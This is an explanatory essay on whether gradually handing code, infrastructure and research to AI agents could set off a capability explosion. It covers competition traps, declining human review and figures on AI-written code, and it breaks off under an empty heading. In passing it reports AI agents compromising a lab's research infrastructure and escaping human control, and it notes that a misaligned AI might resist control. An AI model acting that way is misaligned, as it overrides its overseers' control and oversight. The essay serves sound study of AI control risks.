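# Deployment-driven capability growth: could handing code and infrastructure to AI set off a capability explosion?

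## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

A capability explosion is a hypothetical period of months or a few years in which AI capability grows ever faster because AI is driving its own improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, and its best-known version begins with a single machine clever enough to design a better one. The deployment argument begins instead with companies handing AI systems the work of writing software, running computers and doing much ordinary office work, usually in small steps that each look reasonable. According to the argument, these steps could add up to an explosion that nobody decided to start.

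### The terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An agent is an AI system that uses a model to act over many steps, such as running code, reading the result, changing a server's settings and trying again. Deployment means putting AI to real work, including work inside the company that built it. Delegation means giving an AI system a task and the authority to act on it.

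All of this requires computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which compute has three uses. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including any agents that help with the research. A company has a limited number of chips, so the time a chip spends serving customers is unavailable for experiments.

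Developers can get more from the same chips by raising algorithmic efficiency, which means using less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that better algorithms alone cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite estimates from three to six times a year, depending on the measure. They add that most of the gain has come from many small changes, with only a minor part from breakthroughs such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). This matters for the deployment argument because small changes to code are what companies find easiest to delegate.

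A feedback loop exists when an output of a process returns to it as an input. Most technologies have feedback loops (people use computers to design computers, for example), so finding one is little evidence of an explosion. Fast growth is also little evidence, because in an explosion the growth rate itself has to rise. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), larger spending on chips (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get roughly tenfold growth a year in what they call effective compute, but tenfold every year is a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues define a testable version of the claim, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stop growing.

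People also use the terms "AI R&D automation" and "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 uses the first for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and notes that the second often means the full automation of that work, with no human intervention. Other writers use the second term more broadly, for any technology that contributes to its own improvement.

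### Five premises

The argument needs five things to be true.

1. Trust: when AI systems perform well, organisations give them more authority and check them less.
2. Competition: rivalry makes the next step hard to refuse and the last one hard to undo.
3. Return: some of the delegated work improves AI itself, or supplies what AI development consumes, such as compute, money and data.
4. Strength: the gains that come back outweigh diminishing returns.
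5. No brake: nothing slows the process in time, and nobody stops it.

Trust and competition explain why people hand work to AI, but not why AI capability would grow. Agents could run every payroll and hotel booking while capability improved only slowly. The other three premises would be enough for an explosion that companies pursued on purpose, and some companies may be pursuing one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, starting such a feedback loop is the stated plan of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Nobody decided" is therefore defensible only as the weaker claim that an explosion would not need such a plan, not as the claim that nobody wanted one. Customers, team leaders and data-centre operators could keep the loop going between them without intending to cause an explosion.

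The trust premise may hold even among people who worry about the outcome. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts gradual AI progress with the first nuclear test and particle colliders, where there was a clear threshold and somebody could demand a safety case before anyone crossed it. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each step without weighing the risk carefully. The post's examples are very limited, as it acknowledges, but the mechanism is plausible.

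The return premise is the best supported of the five. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that leading AI companies already use their own systems to speed up research and development, so each generation of AI contributes to the next. AISI gave the same account ten months later.

Strength is much harder to establish. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because the remaining ideas get harder to find. AI would have to overcome that trend, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that it does not yet. They estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself. They put the figure since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent and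 think it is rising.

Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to slow growth eventually, as it does in natural systems, but say that nobody knows at what point. Friction can also be political. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatable" from "automated" because regulation or the slow spread of new methods might lead companies to keep employing people in research that AI could do just as well.

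### From a bug-fixer to a training cluster

A hypothetical example shows how the premises connect. An AI company gives its engineers an assistant that proposes bug fixes, and an engineer reads every proposal before it goes into the code. After four months, the engineers have accepted nearly all of the proposals and now only skim them. The team then lets the assistant make small fixes on its own whenever the automated tests pass. This illustrates the trust premise, and the engineers' trust is reasonable because the assistant's record is good.

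Later the head of the team considers bringing full review back, but decides against it because it would add two days to every release and a rival releases weekly. This illustrates the competition premise.

Some of the bugs are in the software that runs the training cluster, the thousands of linked chips on which the company trains and tests its models. When jobs crash at night, the chips stand idle until somebody wakes up, so the team lets the assistant restart them. This gives it authority over machines as well as text. Restarting a job on a broken machine is pointless, so the team also lets the assistant move jobs. On a crowded cluster, moving jobs already more or less determines which experiments run first, so the team then lets it choose the order. Trust has grown at each step, but now the return premise applies too, because more experiments finish each week, the researchers use the results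 in the next model, and that model takes over the assistant's job.

The strength premise requires each successor to find gains that its predecessor missed, in training methods for instance, and to improve at finding them faster than they become hard to find. Eliminating waste is not enough, because that gain can't be repeated. Suppose the chips used to stand idle a fifth of the time. A perfect agent would raise useful output from 80 to 100, a gain of one quarter, and no later agent could raise it further by reducing idle time. If idle time is all that agents can fix, the company becomes somewhat faster, but there is no capability explosion.

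The company could still take the permissions back, but by this time the engineers who ran the cluster by hand have moved to other work, and a month without the agent would mean a month of late training runs. The no-brake premise requires only that nobody stops the process soon enough, so it can hold even if stopping is possible.

Much of this is already ordinary practice. According to AISI, as of November 2026 agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Once an agent picks the order of experiments, it begins to take over some of the work that people still do.

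### Three older pictures

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, creating a loop of improvement. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "unquestionably" was too strong, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stall even a machine like that.

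The deployment argument keeps Good's loop but drops his requirement that it start with a machine better than people at everything. Delegation starts when a system is good enough, or cheap enough, at one task. Good also expected to reach such a machine through a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, so he had no reason to ask what less capable machines would be doing in the meantime.

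In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If that version is already very capable, it will have transformed the world before the better one arrives. Under the test he proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so this takeoff is slow only in relative terms. The name has misled newcomers into expecting a distant date, and the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

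The deployment argument takes from Christiano the idea that AI progress is gradual and involves many actors. If useful AI arrives long before overwhelming AI, delegation has plenty of time to spread, and there is no obvious moment at which to object. But Christiano's test concerns the whole economy, whereas a feedback loop inside a few AI companies could strengthen for some time before world output changed much.

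The closest earlier version of this claim is Eric Drexler's. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that an explosion needs a self-improving machine. Drexler reasoned that if advances in AI allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, they will also allow people to automate the remaining parts of AI research, since those are human tasks too. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, define research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". On this view, the whole system of tools, companies and researchers improves, and no single program has to rewrite itself. Drexler also warned that fixating on full automation would distract people from partial automation, which can already speed up further automation.

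This is the return premise almost word for word. Another of Drexler's expectations has proved less accurate, which helps the deployment argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a review of the report in light of large language models, Drexler acknowledges that he expected specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one general technology now translates, converses and writes code. A company that improves its model for customers' software has therefore probably improved it for its own training code too, even if it didn't intend to.

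Drexler distinguishes tactical execution from strategic advice and argues that even fierce competition gives decision-makers little reason to cede strategy to machines. He may be right, but the loop can run even if people delegate only tactical decisions. In the invented company, people handed over restarts, job placement and the order of a queue without ever asking an agent whether to build a more powerful model.

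### Fast growth and loss of control

Capability growth and loss of human control can each happen without the other, so a capability explosion is not necessarily a disaster.

Drexler hoped for growth without loss of control. He distinguishes three roles for people in AI research. Participants work inside the research loop and may slow it down, guides set objectives and assess results, and monitors watch for trouble and intervene. Guides and monitors can work outside the loop, so research could run at full speed under supervision. The weak point is the assumed separation between basic research, which need not touch the outside world, and applications, which do. An agent with authority over a company's servers belongs to both categories, because it manages real machines that the research depends on.

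In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate self-sustaining growth under control, though not as evidence about AI. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress. Yudkowsky also notes that, unlike uranium, a capable AI system with the wrong goals might resist control.

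Loss of control without explosive growth is easier to imagine. Trust and competition are enough to cause it if an organisation gives agents wide permissions, stops checking them and forgets how to do the work itself, even with no increase in capability. 80,000 Hours writes that swarms of AI agents have already escaped human control, and this did not require a capability explosion.

The two dangers reinforce each other. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring what new systems can do, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. In turn, an organisation that can no longer take authority back from its agents has lost one way to slow capability growth.

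## How could this happen without anyone deciding on it?

In the invented company, people made a series of small decisions about one bug-fixing assistant, and nobody decided to speed up AI progress. Several writers have tried to explain how such decisions could add up across a whole economy. Most of them worried more about people losing control than about fast capability growth, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a capability explosion.

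### Ordinary reasons to hand over control

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter (Sotala, 2019), describes a company putting a powerful AI system in charge because the business then runs faster and more cheaply. This is an easier route to control than the one assumed in much early writing on AI risk, where developers would want to keep the system locked up and the system would try to get out. The company can give an existing system more to control or upgrade it until it does what people used to do. In practice these blend together, and an upgrade can take a person out of a process without anyone having discussed whether that person should be there.

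Control can even pass to an AI system without any formal change. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), a blog post summarising the chapter, gives the example of an AI system that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), contains a rough version of the return premise. It argues that AI-run businesses would make up a growing share of the economy, and that this would strengthen the incentive both to develop AI and to give it control.

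The account assumes that AI systems run businesses better than people do and that companies can afford the mistakes. Sotala accepts that established firms will be held back because a company that hands over too much bears the losses itself. But start-ups have less to lose, and if they succeed by taking the risk, established firms have to follow. The chapter's precedent is algorithmic trading. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software glitch, and other firms went on trusting software with enormous sums. A large loss therefore need not end a practice, though trading firms bear most of their own losses and may have judged the risk correctly.

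### Two firms and an approval step

Pressure from rivals is easier to examine with numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar software, and each requires a person to approve every change an AI agent makes. When the firms are equally fast, each earns $10 million a month. A firm that drops approval works faster and takes $5 million a month from a rival that keeps it. Dropping approval also leads to more bad failures, which cost the firm $3 million a month on average.

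| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| **A removes approval** | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 12 by removing it and 10 by keeping it. If B removes approval, A earns 7 by removing it and 5 by keeping it. Removing approval is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms end up with 7 when they could each have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both firms are careful and understand the payoffs in the table.

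Suppose a faster firm takes profit *s* from a slower one, and the extra failures cost a firm *c* on average. Removing approval gains a firm *s* − *c* whatever the other firm does, but if both remove it, each is worse off by *c* than if both had kept it. The trap therefore exists whenever *c* is greater than zero but smaller than *s*.

One way out of the trap is to make failures more expensive. If courts or insurers made each firm pay 6 for its extra failures instead of 3, a firm that removed approval alone would earn 9, less than the 10 it earns by keeping approval, so both firms would keep it. Making approval quicker would also help, because a firm would gain less by dropping it. There is also no trap if the agent does at least as well without the reviewer, so that *c* is zero or less. Both firms then gain from removing approval, although the table leaves out any harm to third parties.

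Under other rules, a firm's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a regulator fines a firm 3 for removing approval while its rival keeps it. Removing approval alone now earns 9, so a firm keeps approval if it expects its rival to keep it, and removes it if it expects its rival to remove it. A belief that everyone is racing can then cause the race, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the bank run to argue more broadly that gradual AI scenarios leave out how people interpret and react to events.

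Firms A and B may also face the same choice every month. Each can then keep approval until the other cheats, and drop it permanently if that happens. Cheating gains a firm 2 in the first month and loses it 3 in every later month, so it leaves the firm worse off if the firm values each month at more than 40 per cent of the one before. If the cheating stays hidden for three months, that threshold rises to about 74 per cent. A company can easily drop an internal approval step without others noticing, and a firm that expects the race to end soon with a single winner has little reason to care about later months.

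The trap probably gets tighter as agents improve. Say an agent needs ten hours for a change and a person needs two hours to approve it. Removing approval makes the firm 1.2 times as fast. Once the agent needs only one hour, removing the same two-hour step makes the firm three times as fast. Meanwhile the agent presumably makes fewer bad mistakes, so *s* rises while *c* falls. (If *c* falls all the way to zero, the trap disappears, but so does the firms' reason to keep approval.)

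Nothing in the table is specific to AI development, so it is relevant to a capability explosion only when the approvals are in AI research or in something that AI research uses. The gain from speed may be larger in those cases, because a firm that finishes its research sooner also starts on the next model sooner.

### Does it matter who takes each step?

A real economy has thousands of firms, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks it hardly matters which of them does what. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) uses the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on who fills which role, because the group still arrives if people at the front and back swap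 places. Persuading one person not to go can be harder than persuading the whole group.

In the post's main story, the "production web", technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin trading mostly with each other. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have no human workers, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

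In another of Critch's versions, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries give way. Every version ends the same way because competition acts as a control loop, rewarding whoever produces faster, whatever order the steps come in. If this is right, shutting down or reforming one company would achieve little.

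Three versions of a story by one author are weak evidence that the ending is robust, because the author chose the ending. But something a little like it happened inside OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities led the company to restrict where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the company analysed. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use barely changed.

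The same document also describes a counterexample. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service the training ran on, and reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply. A broad restriction may therefore stop a process that gets around narrow ones, at least within one company under one management.

### What if every AI does what its owner wants?

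The production web ends badly even for the companies' own shareholders, which is odd. Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff came up earlier, pressed this point in the comments under Critch's post. He argued that a company run by "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what its owners want, could also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. It would compete just as well, and its owners could spend the proceeds on whatever they valued, including their own survival. If the machines destroy their owners instead, the cause is their misalignment, and competition explains only why somebody gave them so much freedom.

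Christiano also doubted that caring about people costs enough to matter. He considered an owner who reinvests 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everybody else reinvests 99 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. In the simplest growth model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third. In both cases the owner ends up thousands of times richer.

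Critch answered with a scenario close to the payoff table. A board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board can arrange it. Christiano responded that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how much work the checks would take. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, only fierce competition would lead companies to drop them, but if they take a large part of the effort of building the system, almost any competition would.

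Christiano's reply grants much of the deployment argument, because his aligned firms hand over just as much work as Critch's do, and just as quickly. If he is right, people keep the benefits, but AI capability still grows as fast. Alignment could help slow that growth only indirectly. Another commenter asked why an honest automated chief executive wouldn't warn its board about where things were heading and suggest a deal with the other companies, and it could do so.

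Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* moves the argument from companies to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to take part. Once machines are more competitive in nearly every role, that need weakens, and institutions can drift away from human interests even if no AI system tries to seize power. In Jedlička's summary, people lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI-generated material transforms the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation.

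People may not be able to use one of these systems to protect their position in another. For example, politics may not protect their economic position. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, points out that companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them earn still more.

The paper assumes that machines become the better choice almost everywhere, and that people don't fight back effectively. Thomas Larsen disputes the conclusion in much the same way as Christiano. He writes in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that if AI systems are aligned with any people at all, they will compete on behalf of those people and hand over whatever surplus they produce. This is a good answer for people who own such systems, but a weaker one for people who live on wages and own nothing that the machines are working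 for.

Jedlička disputes the other assumption, objecting that the paper describes only feedback that makes things worse and that its society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised, protested and changed course, and a threat to most people's livelihoods seems likely to provoke at least some of that. This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It is weaker against a capability explosion, which might need only a few years and a few companies, because a social movement takes time to form and needs something visible to oppose. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more useful for explaining why society might fail to slow AI development than for explaining what makes AI more capable.

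### The leading laboratories are doing it on purpose

All these arguments explain how something could happen without anyone aiming at it. But the companies best placed to start a capability explosion have announced that they are trying to automate AI research, and have given target dates.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the same dates at the event. Altman called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information described an automated researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

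On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had the intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards the 2028 goal. That later system would be considerably different because it could set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) explains. But OpenAI says the planned researcher would work under human supervision, so the published target falls short of an AI system that builds its successor with no people involved.

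Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company, like OpenAI, is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend, taken far enough and with enough compute, leads to a system that can design its own successor. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that for the models of his company xAI, "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted in Hashim's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, thinks people should react with open disbelief to such wealthy companies trying to fully automate AI research.

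A company that has set a date for an automated researcher has decided to build it, which is the strongest objection to the idea of an explosion that nobody decided on.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided to build components that may add up to recursive self-improvement (RSI), but have left open whether they want RSI itself. OpenAI writes that its reasons for building automated researchers do not mean "that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it does not yet know how to reach the full version safely. Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". The distinction between building the components and pursuing RSI is real but small, because both companies can foresee that outcome and have published warnings about it.

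### What "nobody decided" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and the objection affects them differently.

- Nobody decides anything.
- People decide each step, but nobody decides on the total.
- A few people decide, and everybody else lives with the result.

People would still be making decisions even if no laboratory had ever announced a goal, because somebody grants every permission. Even in the production web, people buy the management software and boards approve the budget.

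Most of the people involved, such as customers and data-centre operators, decide on individual steps but not on the total. This is true of the heads of the laboratories only in a weaker sense, because they know what the steps could lead to. They are like the two firms in the payoff table, which also know what they are doing and take the step anyway.

A trapped firm, unlike one that wants an explosion, would sign a binding agreement if it could check that its rivals were keeping it, because it prefers 10 to 7. Available evidence suggests that many people in the industry feel trapped. The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the interviewer in a study of self-improving AI, reports that 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. It adds that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief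 scientist, have signed an open statement asking for ways to pace automated AI development. Signing a statement is much easier than giving up a lead, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The objection strengthens the reading that a few people are deciding for everyone else. A small number of people chose OpenAI's dates, and the consequences could affect everybody. OpenAI itself writes that whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices", but no electorate has made such a choice. This reading is compatible with the previous one, because their separate steps may add up to a result none of them would choose.

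The two readings call for different remedies. If thousands of firms each take a small step, persuading any one of them achieves little, and the incentives would have to change for all of them. If a handful of companies and the governments above them make the important choices, an agreement is at least conceivable. Carl Shulman made this second argument in reply to Critch. He said that the actors with the power to force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with each other, and have enough resources to give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

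## How does trust in AI systems grow, and what have they been given so far?

Companies rarely hand a whole job to an AI system at once. They usually widen its authority one kind of action at a time. In software, where delegation has gone furthest, the steps look roughly like this:

1. Suggesting: the system proposes something, and a person uses it or ignores it.
2. Acting with approval for each action: the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command.
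3. Acting with blanket approval: a person allows a whole class of actions in advance and perhaps reads the result afterwards.
4. Being checked by another AI: a second system decides whether an action or a finished change may go ahead.
5. Acting unchecked: the change goes live, and people look at it only if something breaks.

Code completion, in which a model offers the next few words or lines as a programmer types, belongs to the suggesting step. According to Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), many engineers enthusiastic about AI had already used it by 2024. Agents that run commands themselves came into wide use only in 2025.

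One agent can be on several steps at the same time. A programmer might give it blanket approval to edit files and run tests on a laptop, while the company still requires a colleague to approve the proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that companies designed this last check for human authors. A reviewer could ask a human author months later why a line was there, but once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. The same approval therefore gives a company less assurance than it used to.

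People seem to move up these steps with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of people using its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had apparently stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble instead, which is not obviously a worse way to supervise. Some of the difference may come from selection, since people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it for 750 sessions.

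### When does a review stop being worth the money?

Suppose a person spends $20 worth of working time reviewing one change, and an error that gets through costs $2,000. If the agent makes an error in a fraction *p* of its runs and the reviewer catches every one, a review saves *p* × $2,000 on average. If the error rate is below 1 per cent, that saving is less than $20, so the company loses money by reviewing.

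The company doesn't know the error rate, but it can estimate an upper limit from a clean record. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs in a row without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. After 300 clean runs, the company can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* runs without an error. An agent that makes 30 changes a day can build up a record of 300 in ten working days.

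Now suppose that once in 100,000 runs the agent also does something that costs $10 million, such as deleting a customer database and its backups. The expected cost is $100 a run, five times the price of a review. But there is only a 0.3 per cent chance of such a failure in 300 runs, so the team will almost certainly see a clean record and drop the review.

If 1,000 teams do this and each then lets its agent make another 300 changes, they save $6 million in reviews between them. On average they also suffer three disasters, which cost $30 million in total. Nearly all the teams come out ahead and have no reason to think they made a mistake. Reviewing changes for this one failure is worth the money unless the failure happens less than once in 500,000 runs, and a team would need 1.5 million runs without a failure to be confident of that. At 30 changes a day, that would take about 200 years.

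The teams may still have been right to stop reviewing. A person who has read 300 good changes in a row is probably skimming, and if they would catch only one disaster in ten, review reduces the expected loss from the rare failure by $10 a run but costs $20. It may be better to limit the damage from a failure. If the agent cannot delete the backups, a bad run might cost $100,000 instead of $10 million, and the expected loss falls from $100 a run to $1.

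The rule of three also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A record of 300 bug fixes is weak evidence of what an agent will do once it can restart machines, and strictly speaking the count should start over whenever the company installs a new model. I suspect that few teams keep count, and that confidence in the old setup carries over to the new one.

### From recommending to controlling: Google's cooling system

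Google took several of these steps before coding agents existed. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that neural networks trained on sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. The system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them.

The operators learned from the system, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) reports that they also complained that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

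Every five minutes, DeepMind's cooling AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that uses the least energy within a set of safety limits. It discards actions in which it has low confidence. A local control system then checks the chosen action against the operators' own limits before carrying it out. Operators can take back control at any time, and conventional automatic rules then run the cooling. DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, savings rose from 12 per cent at the start to around 30 per cent within months, as the system gathered more data.

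As with the $20 review, the human step had become the expensive part. Google replaced it with several automatic checks and kept a fallback that did not depend on the AI. Cooling is also unusually easy to delegate because energy use is simple to measure, results arrive quickly, and the system can choose only from a short list of actions. A coding agent with access to a company's servers can do almost anything an engineer could do there, so nobody can write down all the limits in advance.

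Google may since have gone further by giving agents control of part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. The claim comes from *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, a short November 2026 news item from Radar Digital, a minor outlet. The item doesn't specify how large that part is.

### How much of the code do machines write?

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

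The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the figure at 20 to 30 per cent for some projects in April 2025. These companies don't all measure the same thing, as *Agentic process evidence* warns, so the differences between their figures mean little.

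The rise within a single organisation is better evidence. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) tracked one organisation's submitted code for a year, using records of how each part was written. Across the main programming languages, the AI-generated share rose from 29 per cent in April 2025 to 69 per cent in March 2026. In C++, a language common in software that has to run fast, mostly AI-written changes rose from 28 to 60 per cent of all changes. Their median length was 11 lines, against 15 for human-written changes.

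AI can write code without having authority over it. Google says that its engineers approve the AI-generated code. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, reports that only 11.9 per cent of Google's pull requests involve very little human interaction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

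*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 changes each week that its AI agents wrote entirely by themselves. When Stripe introduced these agents, it said that people still reviewed their work. The same review reports that teams at the online-shop company Shopify now have to show why AI cannot do a job before they ask to hire someone. A rule like that makes managers justify keeping a task with people instead of justifying handing it to AI.

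People also make most of the later changes to code written by agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) counted the commits, or saved sets of changes, that modified existing code. Humans made 88.6 per cent of the modifications to code that agents had written under human supervision, and 85.7 per cent of those to code by Devin, an agent that works more independently. They made 96.9 per cent of the modifications to human-written code. Agents therefore make a larger share of the changes to agent-written code than to human-written code, but codebases that agents both write and maintain are still unusual.

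### Are people still checking?

A reviewer can approve a code change after an hour of careful reading or with one click. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of how carefully people reviewed changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. It measured how many of these pull requests had a formal review by at least one person other than the author, and how many comments human reviewers left per thousand lines.

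Both measures fell as signs of AI use increased. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests contained traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many programmers leave no trace. Review also declined for pull requests with no detected AI use, so growing trust in AI may not be the cause. AI-assisted changes received less review than others, but that gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. Overloaded reviewers would produce much the same pattern as trusting ones. This may not matter much for the deployment argument, since checking declines either way.

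*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-generated code in public projects, argues that the volume of code alone makes thorough reading unlikely. One of its examples is a security weakness in how a program ran system commands, which a human maintainer fixed three weeks later.

The record of faults also doesn't explain why companies check less. According to *Vibe Coding*, the software-analytics firm Faros AI followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams and by May 2026 had found that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than the individual gains from using AI. These teams kept going despite seeing more errors, which fits competition or enthusiasm better than the simple account of trust, in which teams relax because they see fewer errors.

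### Letting AI check AI

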